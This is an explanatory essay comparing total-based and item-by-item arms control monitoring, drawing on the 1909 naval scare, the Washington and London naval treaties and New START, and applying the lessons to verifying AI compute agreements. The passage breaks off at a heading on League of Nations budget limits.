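# Quantity-based and item-by-item approaches to arms control monitoring

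## What can be counted, and what a decision needs from the count

In arms control, rival states agree to restrain the weapons they develop, build, hold or use. To make such an agreement, or to decide whether to speed up or slow down its own programme in response to a rival's, a state needs to know what the rival has and what it will soon have. There are two broad ways to keep track of this. Under an aggregate approach, the state tracks one total for many different items, such as a navy's tonnage, a defence budget, a stock of plutonium or the computing power in a country's data centres. Under an item-by-item approach, it limits, counts or matches particular weapons separately, such as battleships or missiles of a given type. Between the world wars, the naval powers quarrelled over which approach to use.

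The broadest aggregate is a state's mobilisation level, which is how much money, industry, material and skilled labour it has committed to a military or technological effort, and how fast that commitment is growing. It measures the inputs to an effort rather than the weapons produced so far. In a paper on international security, OpenAI argues that general technological advances and long-run shifts in economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than specific weapons did. OpenAI sells a general-purpose technology and has an interest in that view, but if it is even partly right, counting only weapons gives a late and incomplete measure of a rival's strength.

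Monitoring means collecting information about a rival, with or without its consent. Verification means using that information to judge whether the rival is keeping an agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report for the United States Congress, that judgement is ultimately political because the evidence almost always leaves some uncertainty. Much of the evidence comes from national technical means, which are the satellites, radars and listening posts that a state operates from outside the rival's territory.

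### Limits, checks and responses

People who argue about totals and item counts often confuse three questions: what an agreement limits, how the parties check compliance, and how an observer responds. Answering one does not settle the others.

New START, the strategic arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010 and that lapsed in February 2026, limited each side's total arms and let each side choose its own mix within the limits. Each could have up to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers combined, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Monitoring still went item by item. Every missile and heavy bomber under the limits carried a serial number, a shared database listed which ones were at each site, and inspectors could visit to check the numbers.

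A total also needs a counting rule, which is an agreement on how much each object adds to it. New START counted the warheads mounted on each missile but counted every bomber as one warhead, whatever its load. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) called this a "fake" counting rule, since a force could comply with the limit of 1,550 and still hold more than 1,550 weapons. The rule made bombers easy to count, but it also meant that the treaty total was not the actual size of the arsenal.

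In the 2002 Moscow Treaty, the United States and Russia each promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on 31 December 2012, but they never agreed on what counted as a deployed warhead. As a result, the Congressional Research Service notes, each side declared whatever number it wanted to count, and neither could confirm the other's figure.

New START set broader totals than the 1991 START treaty, but its checks were not uniformly less detailed. The 1991 treaty placed a separate ceiling of 1,100 warheads on mobile missiles inside its overall total. New START dropped that ceiling but extended serial numbers from mobile missiles to every missile and bomber under its limits. It also ended permanent monitoring at the gates of missile factories.

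*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of the same independence. It scores the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100, with most weight on the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. New START, which capped totals, scored 56.8, and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned one class of missile, scored 53.7. The researchers chose the weights themselves and the work came out of a two-day workshop, so the scores are not precise to the decimal. Still, the cap on totals and the ban on a type had checks of about the same intensity.

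A state can respond to a rival by matching or by pacing. Matching means answering each rival system with one of the same kind, which is how CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* describes past arms races. Pacing means setting the speed of one's own programme according to the rival's progress or to risk. The essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reasons this way when it converts a tenfold American lead in total computing power into a lead of one to two years. A state can pace itself by an item count or by a total, and neither requires a treaty.

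### A rival that changes its mix, then its factories

A hypothetical example shows where each approach fails. A rival spends 10 billion a year on strategic weapons. A bomber costs 200 million and a missile 50 million. In the second year, the rival moves most of the money from bombers to missiles. In the third and fourth years, it keeps deliveries the same and spends another 5 billion a year on a new missile plant, which opens in the fifth year.

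| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Years 3 and 4 (each) | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers delivered | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Missiles delivered | 40 | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Spending on factories (billion) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total spending (billion) | 10 | 10 | 15 | 18 |

A watcher who tracks only total spending sees no change between the first and second years, even though missile deliveries have quadrupled. A watcher who counts weapons by type sees the switch from bombers to missiles immediately, which matters if the watcher's defences can stop bombers but not missiles. In the third year, total spending rises, so the spending watcher can tell that something is growing. The weapons counter still sees 10 bombers and 160 missiles, and learns of the expansion only when the extra missiles leave the plant in the fifth year.

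The spending watcher does not know what the money is for, though. A rise from 10 to 15 billion could be a missile plant or a pay rise, and the total may not change at all if the rival books the plant under a civilian ministry. Some totals also give no early warning. A watcher who added up finished weapons would have noticed the switch in the second year, when deliveries rose from 80 to 170, but would have missed the factory, just as the item counter did. Only a total of inputs can show a buildup before the weapons are finished. The item counter could also get early warning by adding factories to the list of things to count.

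*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes a historian who says that aerial photographs in the 1930s could give a fair estimate of a rival's air strength but revealed little about its reserves or its potential for wartime mobilisation. British officials had worried in 1921 that conscription gave France trained mechanics whom it could draft into its air force in an emergency, and a count of French aircraft would not have included these mechanics.

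### When a total can support a decision

A total is useful for arms control or pacing when it meets four conditions.

A quantity-based limit needs a common unit so that different items can be added together. Money, tons and warheads can all serve, though each has drawbacks. The 1991 START treaty limited the combined throw-weight of each side's missiles (roughly, the payload they can lift) to 3,600 metric tons. This unit let negotiators add large and small missiles together. To check the total, each side had to let the other record the data that its missiles broadcast during flight tests, which is still a check on individual items.

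The unit also needs a stable link to military value. Each added unit should increase the rival's strength by about the same amount from year to year, whichever item supplies it. This condition fails in the second year of the invented example, because a billion spent on missiles did not threaten the watcher in the same way as a billion spent on bombers. The conversion of a tenfold computing lead into one or two years also depends heavily on this condition, since it holds only while a given amount of computing gives both countries about the same result.

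The error in the count must also be known. An estimate of 100 can show that a rival has stayed under a ceiling of 110 if the error is 5 either way, but not if it is 20. Inspectors of nuclear material, whose accounts carry known measurement errors, have formal methods for making this judgement. Completeness, meaning whether a declaration covers everything that exists, is a harder problem than measurement error. Hidden stocks can only make the true figure higher than the declared one, and reweighing the declared stock will not reveal them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that an early system of nuclear inspections, built around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Fortunately, in every one of those cases the weapons programme came to light or ended before it had produced a weapon.

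Finally, the decision depends on warning time. In the 1970s, the United States considered a treaty adequately verifiable if it had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset them. The time from the first visible sign to a usable weapon, minus the delay in noticing and believing that sign, must therefore be at least as long as the monitoring state needs to respond. Whether the same total passes this test can depend on whether that state has idle shipyards. Many analysts at the time doubted that Washington would respond to Soviet violations even if it detected them, and more warning is worth very little to a government that is unlikely to respond.

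How strictly these conditions apply depends on the decision. A treaty needs a limit that both sides can recognise, which requires an agreed unit and a measurement error that is small compared with the violations that matter. A state that only wants to set its own pace can use a less precise figure if the trend is clear, but nobody has promised to help it measure, and its rival may be trying to mislead it.

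### Computing power as a total

In artificial intelligence, the obvious candidate for a total is compute, the computing power available for AI. Developers build the largest models on AI chips, processors designed to do many simple calculations at once. In a training run, thousands of these chips work together to adjust the numbers inside a model until it performs well. Using the trained model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. Work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second, while the size of a training run is an amount, in FLOP. If a chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, 10,000 such chips running for 100 days at 40 per cent of that speed perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that a limit could apply to either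 the rate or the amount. These limits differ because a country with few chips can reach a large amount by running them for longer.

Chips, like warheads, are physical objects made at particular sites, and the checks proposed for them look similar. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists documented transfers along the supply chain, inventory audits and inspection of chip factories. But a chip, unlike a warhead, has no fixed purpose, and the chips that serve an existing chatbot could also train a dangerous new model. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore provides for checks on what chips are doing as well as on where they are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using a total to check what chips are doing. Power meters and similar sensors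 would give an estimate of all the computing done in a data centre, and the declared uses would have to add up to it. A separate search would look for undeclared data centres.

The total may well be easier to learn than the location of each item. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company but had identified the facilities for only 15 per cent of the chips. It had looked only for large sites using public sources, so a government could certainly locate more. The world or national total might be enough for pacing, but under an agreement that forbids certain training runs, monitors would still have to do most of the work of locating chips.

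The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap, because it sees the real contest as an industrial one over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, liken AI to electricity and doubt that states could agree on what counts as "AI", though they think limits on some military uses are possible. These are good reasons to doubt an item-by-item count of AI systems, but weaker reasons to doubt monitoring of the inputs. The contest the institute describes is one of mobilisation, and a measure of mobilisation would try to add up a rival's computing power, factories, talent and energy. Whether an agreement could limit these inputs is a separate question, and the institute's point that arms control was never built for the job is a stronger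 objection there.

### What watching exposes

The watcher's difficulties so far have been with measurement, and a rival could remove most of them by giving the watcher more access. Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals so rarely do this, given that arming is expensive for everyone. They point to a trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement must let the watcher see enough to be likely to catch cheating, but not learn so much else that attacking or outbuilding the other side becomes more attractive than keeping the agreement. Sometimes no level of transparency meets both conditions, so no agreement is possible.

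Their model makes the first requirement exact. In each period one state may pay a cost *k* for a chance *λ* of acquiring a new weapon. If the attempt fails, the watcher still detects it with probability *τ*. An agreement that relies on the watcher's own intelligence, with no access to the other side's territory, is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

Here *δ* is the weight both sides give to the next period, *S* is the surplus the agreement creates by avoiding a race or a war, and *G* is how much better off the arming state would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished. The left side is the reward a cheat stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of exposure, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

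Suppose, for illustration, that *δ* is 0.95, *k* is 0.2, *S* is 3 and *G* is 8. If an attempt to arm has a 20 per cent chance of success in each period, the watcher must be able to detect about one failed attempt in three. If the rival can arm twice as fast, with a 40 per cent chance of success, the watcher must be able to detect more than 99 in 100. The faster a rival can arm, the better the watcher's intelligence must be, which is another form of the condition on warning time.

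Inspections can raise *τ*, and in the model some level of inspection is always sufficient, provided that inspectors learn nothing else of military use. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, they would have learned more. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces because these were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived in them, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The United States took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

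A total can avoid this problem because it gives away less detail than a list of sites and serial numbers, but sometimes the total itself is secret. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspection partly because it might reveal that stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level". An item check, meanwhile, can reveal very little. For the INF Treaty, American negotiators devised a sensor for a missile factory's exit that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing anything about the design of the others. Much depends on what other secrets inspectors could learn while counting. Baker expects AI companies to object that inspection could expose their software and data, but thinks this is manageable if engineers can develop ways to inspect chips without reading either.

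Coe and Vaynman argue that the trade-off is worst for things that are small, quick to make at many sites, or hard to tell from civilian goods. Military aircraft between the wars were similar enough to airliners that the great powers never agreed to limit them. Battleships took years to build, mostly in open yards, and British, American and French officials all thought them nearly impossible to hide. Spies could miss a small excess of tonnage but would notice a large one, and the Washington and London naval treaties limited these ships without inspections.

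## Navies, 1909 to 1936: shipyard capacity, total tonnage and tonnage by class

In 1909 the British government badly misjudged how many battleships Germany would soon have, even though a battleship under construction was hard to hide. The government had good information about German factories but drew the wrong conclusion from it about how many ships Germany would complete. After the First World War the naval powers tried to remove the need for such forecasts by agreeing on tonnage limits, and then spent years arguing over whether to set one total for each navy or a separate total for each class of ship.

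### The scare of 1909

Britain's two-power standard required it to have more modern battleships than the next two naval powers combined. By 1909 "modern" meant dreadnoughts, the type of battleship and faster battle cruiser that began with HMS *Dreadnought* in 1905. Germany's plans seemed easy to follow because its Fleet Laws set out a public building timetable. From that timetable, British officials expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, but early in 1909 they decided that it would probably have 17 and might have 21.

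Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* traces how they reached those numbers. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, had followed German industry for years, mainly through its attaché in Berlin. In 1906 the attaché, Philip Dumas, toured the shipyards and reported that they could build nine battleships, three battle cruisers, 34 small cruisers and 99 destroyers in two years and nine months. If speed mattered more than numbers, six yards could each finish a battleship in two years.

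These reports caused little alarm in London, because a dreadnought's hull took less time to build than its heavy guns and their mountings, the machinery that carried and turned them. The output of turrets therefore seemed to limit the output of battleships, and in Germany most heavy naval guns came from one company, Krupp. Its works at Essen grew by an average of 5.2 acres a year between 1903 and 1908. On a visit in 1907, Dumas learned that Krupp was building two workshops of 22,000 square metres each, solely for German government orders. H. H. Mulliner, who managed a British arms firm, had sent his government a similar warning in 1906, but he stood to profit from a bigger British navy, and the Admiralty wanted confirmation from someone who did not.

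In July 1908 Edmond Slade, the director of naval intelligence, wrote that once Krupp's new plant was running, Germany could start eight or nine battleships a year and finish each in two and a half to three years. Two months earlier, the Admiralty had estimated Britain's maximum at six a year, each delivered two years after the order.

Even so, Krupp's expansion did not prove that Germany meant to build faster. In Hansard (1909), the official report of parliamentary debates, Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy, said that the Admiralty had known about the expansion in the winter of 1907–8, but that Germany needed larger works anyway to carry out its latest published law. When an opposition member later asked why the Admiralty had kept quiet about German capacity since 1906, McKenna replied that Germany had not been able to accelerate in 1906 but could by November 1908 (Hansard,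 1911).

Evidence of early orders changed the Admiralty's view. In October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that two battleships of the 1909 programme had builders about six months ahead of time, and Dumas's successor, Herbert Heath, confirmed it. Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms firm Vickers, went to Germany in February 1909 to check. The Schichau yard at Danzig refused to admit him, so he walked out on the ice in front of it. He saw work on the keel of a large battleship, weeks before the official contract date, on a slip (the sloping berth on which a yard builds a ship) that a small cruiser had just left.

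Dawson also passed on figures for nickel, an ingredient of armour plate and heavy guns. Krupp was buying 1,020 tons for the second half of 1909, roughly what all the main British arms firms together used in a year. One of the main German nickel producers had stopped exporting, which kept about another 700 tons in the country. An Argentine commission looking to buy warships later told the Admiralty that it had seen about a hundred large naval guns nearing completion at Essen.

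The Admiralty had good evidence that Germany could build more ships, had placed orders early and had a busy arms industry. It inferred that ships begun early would also be finished early, but it had no direct evidence for this.

### Four ships, and four more if needed

On 16 March 1909 McKenna told the House of Commons that "we do not know, as we thought we did, the rate" of German construction. Hansard (1910) records an opposition member reading the speech back to him a year later. In it, McKenna said that Germany had had almost no slips large enough for a dreadnought two years before, but that it now had fourteen, with three more on the way, and that its industry could supply the parts for eight battleships a year. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, added that Britain could no longer rely on building in 24 months what took Germany 30.

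Senior admirals had threatened to resign if ministers ignored their warnings. David Lloyd George, who ran the Treasury, and Winston Churchill led the ministers who opposed a large programme. The government then asked Parliament for money for four ships in 1909 and gave notice that it might order four more, to be finished by the spring of 1912. According to rumour, this was simply a bargain between the two camps in the cabinet.

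McKenna offered a better argument for it in July, in Hansard's *Shipbuilding naval policy*. He said that in each of the four years from 1903–4 to 1906–7, the government of the day had announced a programme in the spring and then cut it. He argued that nobody would have acted on the second four ships before July, so naming them as certain in March would have achieved nothing. The government only had to decide before the last date on which an order could still deliver the ships on time. This is an early and quite sophisticated form of pacing. The government worked back from the date of the danger to the latest moment at which it had to choose, and used the months before that moment to collect more information.

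By July the government had decided to build all eight ships. McKenna pointed to new Italian and Austrian programmes of four ships each, and to Germany, which had started eleven large armoured ships in three years while Britain started eight. Arthur Lee, for the opposition, asked why work on the last four had to wait until April 1910 if the danger was as serious as ministers had claimed in March. If they were ordered at once, work could have begun in November 1909 and the ships might have been ready by November 1911.

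### How the forecast failed

In the spring of 1912 Germany had ten dreadnoughts. The forecast of 17 was 70 per cent too high, and the forecast of 21 was more than double the actual number. Even the original forecast of 13, which assumed no acceleration, was three too many. Germany reached 21 only after war broke out in 1914.

The reports of early orders were true. At the end of March 1909 Alfred von Tirpitz, head of the German navy office, admitted that he had promised contracts to two yards the previous autumn. He said that he did this to get a better price, that any early work was the yards' own affair, and that he still expected the ships 36 months after 1 April 1909. Neither of the two ships, the battleship *Oldenburg* and the battle cruiser *Goeben*, entered service early. German yards still took 36 to 40 months to build large warships.

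Seligmann thinks the Admiralty's error most likely came from what its informants could see. Visitors to Essen and the shipyards admired the modern workshops and efficient management. They did not see how often the German navy office changed designs in a hurry or sent its inspectors late, or that one combine made almost all the armour plate and, having no competitor, rarely delivered on time. The Admiralty was right to base its estimate on the slowest component rather than the number of slips, but it thought that component was turrets when it was armour. Such bottlenecks are easy to misidentify from outside because late deliveries are much harder to see than a new factory.

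Historians have also suspected the Admiralty of inventing the threat to win a bigger budget. Seligmann argues convincingly that it did not, since it expressed the same belief in the threat in private letters and internal papers, in one case as late as 1913. It chose the most alarming interpretation of accurate reports, partly because Tirpitz had now ordered ships ahead of schedule after always denying that he did so. Gerald Spicer of the Foreign Office wrote that the important thing was not what the Germans said they were doing but "what they can do when the need arises".

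That test is reasonable when a battleship takes two or three years to build and a delayed response may be useless. But a government that applies it can almost never be reassured. A rival's measured capacity does not fall when the rival shows restraint, and a rival expanding its factories for a programme it has already announced looks the same as one preparing to exceed that programme.

There was also disagreement about which ships to count. Sir William White, a former chief designer of British warships, complained in a letter printed as The Spectator's *The Naval Situation* (1909) that ministers had compared dreadnoughts and almost ignored every other ship. Including the older ships that each navy would still have in 1912 changed the comparison.

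| Older ships in 1912 | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 40 | 20 |
| Tonnage of those battleships | 585,000 | 241,000 |
| Armoured cruisers | 35 | 8 |
| Tonnage of those cruisers | 416,000 | 78,500 |

The older British ships totaled about a million tons, more than three times the German figure. White thought they would remain the main part of British naval strength for years. If he was right, Britain was safe even if Germany had as many dreadnoughts. But if dreadnoughts had made older ships nearly worthless, the million tons added little to Britain's safety. Deciding between these views requires knowing how many old battleships equal one new one, which can't be determined from ship counts or tonnage. Even counting only dreadnoughts, Britain would have 16 in 1912 with the first four ships and 20 with all eight, according to the numbers White took from McKenna. Germany actually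 had ten that year, so 16 would have been enough for British superiority.

### What Washington counted and what it left out

At Washington in February 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) in the ratio 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons once they had completed the agreed scrapping and replacements, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty limited aircraft carriers separately, to 135,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy.

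The treaty also limited each capital ship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns and, with a few exceptions, stopped new capital ship construction for ten years. McKenna had been unable to answer how fast a rival's yards could build. For capital ships, that question now lost most of its importance, because the speed of a rival's yards matters under an agreed total only if the rival breaks the agreement.

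A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight and so changes with every load of coal or oil. To compare ships on a common basis, the signatories used "standard displacement", which is the weight of a surface ship that is complete, fully manned and ready for sea, with all its ammunition, provisions, drinking water and stores, but with no fuel or reserve water for its boilers. The League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930) repeats this definition. A ton is 2,240 pounds. The definition allowed a navy with oceans to cross to carry extra fuel without using up its allowance. But the limit on total tonnage applied to a weight that a ship hardly ever had at sea, so an observer who measured a passing cruiser still had to guess how much fuel was on board.

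Tonnage did not measure fighting power, and admirals knew that two ships of equal weight could differ greatly in guns, armour, speed and range. Writers who say that artificial intelligence has no equivalent of tonnage are therefore comparing it with an imperfect measure. Tonnage worked for battleships because the treaty governed a narrow class of fairly similar ships and also limited their guns.

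The treaty defined a capital ship as one of more than 10,000 tons or with guns larger than 8 inches. Smaller warships, except carriers, had to stay within both limits. The trouble was that each navy could build as many of them as it liked. The American magazine Time reported in 1927 that navies had developed a new "super-cruiser" built up to the limit, with 8-inch guns and a speed of 35 knots, at about $10 million each. Time credited Britain with 14 of them, Japan with four, France with three and Italy with two, while the United States had two under construction. It estimated that the United States would have to spend at least $140 million on such ships if a conference extended the battleship ratio to cruisers.

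The upper limit had become the standard size for new cruisers. A navy that built a 7,000-ton cruiser had to expect it to meet a 10,000-ton one, and the treaty offered no reward for restraint. Because the treaty had capped one form of competition but not a closely related one, spending shifted to the uncapped form.

The United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva in 1927 to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but failed to agree. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, calls this the low point of relations between London and Washington. Geography explains much of the quarrel. Britain had bases all over the world and could use small cruisers anywhere. The United States had few bases but had to defend the distant Philippines, so small, short-range cruisers were much less useful to it. A limit on cruisers could therefore favour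 either country, depending on the size of cruiser it allowed.

### France's total against Britain's classes

France and Italy had refused to attend that conference. They were taking part in negotiations at the League of Nations, whose Preparatory Commission was drafting a general disarmament treaty. In the spring of 1927 France and Britain each presented a draft to the commission. France proposed a single total tonnage for each navy, which each country could divide among classes of ship as it wished. Britain proposed a separate limit for each class.

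France argued, as The Spectator's *Disarmament* (1927) explained, that it needed submarines and destroyers to protect its coasts and had no use for a fleet of large, long-range ships. French delegates said that submarines and destroyers could not carry a war into distant waters, so choosing them was evidence of peaceful intentions. Joseph Paul-Boncour also told the commission, according to the Auckland Star's *Geneva Discussions* (1927), that France had accepted a great inferiority in battleships at Washington and would not now accept restrictions on how it used the rest of its tonnage. A smaller navy could not hope to match a larger one ship for ship, and freedom to specialise was its best chance of getting something useful from a small tonnage allowance.

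Britain's delegate, Lord Cecil, answered that a single total would leave wide room for competition in the size and gun-power of ships and would disturb the Washington settlement, which he thought was working well. The Spectator added that Britain needed large ships to police its empire, while France could put the same tonnage into a much larger number of small craft and might be able to build more than it already had.

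The war had made the British especially anxious about submarines. German submarines had brought the Allies close to defeat, Hall writes, and the Royal Navy's superior battle fleet had been useless against them. The Allies contained the danger only with huge numbers of destroyers and escort vessels, many of them American. A British planner who knew France's total tonnage but not its submarine tonnage would not have known how many escorts Britain needed.

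France and Britain were each right about their own needs. Class limits copied from the great navies would have pushed France towards a smaller version of the British fleet, which would have been of little use against Britain. Limiting only France's total tonnage would have left Britain unable to plan its defences. But Britain's need for information did not by itself justify a fixed limit on every class, since France could have met part of that need by announcing in advance how it would divide its tonnage.

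Britain and France also disagreed about how to check compliance. France wanted a central body to supervise it, even though it also wanted the freer limit. The Spectator defended the British preference for trusting a government's good faith, arguing that endless forms provoke evasion and that no nation with a reputation to lose could risk being caught. The French position makes some sense, because if each navy may choose any mix of ships, the others can rely on its total only if someone has measured every ship in it.

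In 1928 the two governments produced a joint plan. Sartiges, in *The French Chargé (Sartiges) to the Secretary of State*, presented it to the American government on behalf of France. It would have limited four classes:

- capital ships, as the Washington Treaty defined them;
- aircraft carriers of more than 10,000 tons;
- surface ships of up to 10,000 tons with guns of more than 6 inches and up to 8 inches;
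- submarines of more than 600 tons.

Everything else would have been unlimited, including cruisers with guns of 6 inches or less, which suited Britain, and small submarines and all ordinary destroyers, which suited France. The plan would have limited the heavy cruisers that the United States wanted, so Washington disliked it, and it failed. Limits by class can be as permissive as a single limit on total tonnage if the states drafting them exempt the ships they most want.

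### The London figures and the transfer rules

When all five powers met in London in January 1930, they began with the same disagreement. The Spectator (1930) called the French proposal "a slippery eel" because it gave the other delegates no fixed facts to build on. Italy suggested a total for each category, with ratios between the nations within it.

By March a committee of experts had drawn up a compromise. According to the Evening Post's *Plan of Limitation* (1930), it used six main categories: battleships, aircraft carriers, cruisers with guns of more than 6 inches, cruisers with guns of 6 inches or less, destroyers and submarines. For France and Italy, which wanted more freedom, light cruisers and destroyers would count as one category, so that they could divide that tonnage as they liked.

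France and Italy still could not agree on their relative strength, and neither accepted the new limits on the smaller ships. Part III of the London Treaty, signed in April 1930, therefore bound only the other three powers, with the following ceilings in tons.

| Class | United States | Britain and its Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns over 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
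| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |
| Sum of these classes | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 |

The sums in the last row differ by only 3 per cent between Britain and the United States. The first two rows reflect most of the bargaining, in which the Americans received more heavy cruisers and the British more light ones. With a single total, the two governments could have declared themselves equal without settling their dispute over cruisers.

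The treaty let a navy transfer tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10 per cent of the ceiling of the class that received it. It allowed no transfers into heavy cruisers or submarines, the classes that worried other navies most. It also limited some types of ship within a class. Ships of more than 1,500 tons could make up no more than 16 per cent of destroyer tonnage, and ships with a deck for landing aircraft could make up no more than 25 per cent of cruiser tonnage.

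In December 1930 the League's commission finished a draft for all countries that came closer to the French idea. Each navy would have one overall total and would publish how it meant to divide that total among classes. It could change the division later if the new figure for a class did not exceed a separate ceiling and it notified the other parties before laying down the ships. Navies with a total of no more than 100,000 tons (an illustrative figure) could transfer tonnage freely among surface ships. For larger navies, the permitted transfer would shrink as the total grew.

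This arrangement was sensible because it gave a small navy the flexibility it needed while preventing a large one from suddenly changing the character of its fleet. A rival would know about a change before construction began and could adjust its own plans. The draft had gaps, however, since it exempted surface warships of up to 600 tons, and up to 2,000 tons if they were slow, lightly armed and carried no torpedoes. It also proposed limits on naval spending, which have their own difficulties. The commission wrote the draft for a disarmament conference that never produced a treaty, so no navy tested the rules.

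### Ten thousand tons as one cruiser or several submarines

The two sides were arguing about choices such as how a navy could use 10,000 tons. It could build one heavy cruiser of the largest size or five submarines of 2,000 tons each. The London Treaty and the League's draft both generally limited a submarine to 2,000 tons and a 5.1-inch gun.

| Choice | Ships built | Tons used |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruiser of 10,000 tons | 1 | 10,000 |
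| Submarines of 2,000 tons | 5 | 10,000 |
| Submarines of 1,000 tons | 10 | 10,000 |
| Submarines of 600 tons | 16 | 9,600 |

Suppose the navy has filled all the American ceilings from London and wants to exchange one heavy cruiser for submarines. Under the French proposal of 1927 it could do so at once, because its total of 526,200 tons would not change. The cruiser is less than 2 per cent of that total, but the exchange would increase the submarine force by 19 per cent, from 52,700 to 62,700 tons.

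The London Treaty forbade a navy to replace a cruiser with sixteen 600-ton submarines. The League's draft would have allowed it if the submarine ceiling in the navy's transfer table was high enough, and the navy would have had to notify the other parties. The 1928 plan did not count submarines of 600 tons, so the navy could have kept its cruiser and built any number of them.

The exchange also changes how much tonnage a rival needs in response. In an invented example, the rival needs two heavy cruisers, totaling 20,000 tons, to hunt down one raider, and four destroyers of 1,500 tons each to protect its shipping against each submarine. If the first navy has ten submarines instead of the raider, its own total is unchanged, but the rival needs 60,000 tons of destroyers, three times as much. The real ratio could be lower or higher, and submarines might make no difference if a battle between surface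 fleets decided the war. But if the two types of ship require such different responses, no fixed value per ton can be right for both.

This is the strongest point in favour of limits by class, but it matters only when the substitution makes a real difference to the defender. Under the London powers' transfer rule, a navy could replace 10,000 tons of light cruisers with six 1,500-ton destroyers and have 1,000 tons left over. The powers needed to decide which substitutions were dangerous and ban only those.

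### Underweight declarations and the end of the totals

All these schemes depended on countries declaring their ships' weights accurately, and some ships were much heavier than declared. Italy declared its four *Zara*-class heavy cruisers at 10,000 tons, but each displaced more than 11,000. Germany had accepted the 35,000-ton battleship limit in agreements with Britain, and it declared the *Bismarck*, begun in 1936, at that figure. The ship's true standard displacement was about 41,000 tons. Some of the excesses were unintended, because ships often gain weight during construction, but countries had little reason to correct the declared figures.

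This weakness differed from the one in 1909. Foreign navies generally knew that these ships existed, but they could not easily establish the ships' weight in the defined condition, without fuel, and the treaties gave them no right to measure it. A dozen cruisers declared at 10,000 tons each but weighing 11,500 would hide 18,000 tons, nearly the weight of two more cruisers. The hidden weight would be thicker armour or stronger machinery rather than extra ships, so a count of hulls would be correct but would not reveal the advantage.

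The system collapsed because Japan wanted equality with Britain and the United States, which the ratios denied it, and not because of cheating on weights. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty at the end of 1936. At a second London conference it asked for a common upper limit for the largest navies, and in January 1936 it walked out when the others refused. Japan objected to having a smaller total than the others, not to totals as such, since its own proposal was a total.

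Hall's wider lesson from the breakdown is that a system of limits is vulnerable if it does not cover all the relevant countries and weapons. He also credits the treaties with allowing Britain to give up naval supremacy to the United States gracefully, although nobody had planned this. "Parity" in tons was easier to accept than an open admission of decline. A figure can be politically useful in this way even if it is a poor measure of strength.

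Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty in March 1936. It did not limit any navy's total tonnage or its tonnage in any class. It kept limits on individual ships, such as 35,000 tons for a battleship, 23,000 for an aircraft carrier and 2,000 for a submarine. It reduced the limit on battleship guns to 14 inches, but allowed a return to 16 if Japan did not agree. It also suspended construction of cruisers with 8-inch guns and banned capital ships between 8,000 and 17,500 tons to discourage new types between cruisers and battleships.

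The signatories agreed to share information instead of limiting totals. Each would report its building programme in the first four months of every year, and would wait at least four months after giving the others a ship's main particulars before laying the keel. A government could now build as many permitted ships as it could afford, but its treaty partners would have time to respond.

A rule like this would have helped only partly in 1909. Germany would have had to declare the keel that Dawson saw from the ice at Danzig, but not the nickel at Essen or the promises made to the shipyards. The Admiralty would still have had to work out when the armour would arrive.

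## Military spending as a measure of total effort

Limits on tonnage did not cover armies, aircraft or the factories behind them. Spending is the most direct measure of a state's mobilisation level because it covers all of these, from soldiers and shells to shipyards. In Lewis Fry Richardson's mathematical model of arms races, each state responds to its rival's budget. But observers cannot measure a budget from photographs. Between 1930 and 1933 the League of Nations tried to limit spending using states' own accounts. From the 1950s the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried to estimate Soviet spending without help from the Soviet Union.

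### The League's budget limits

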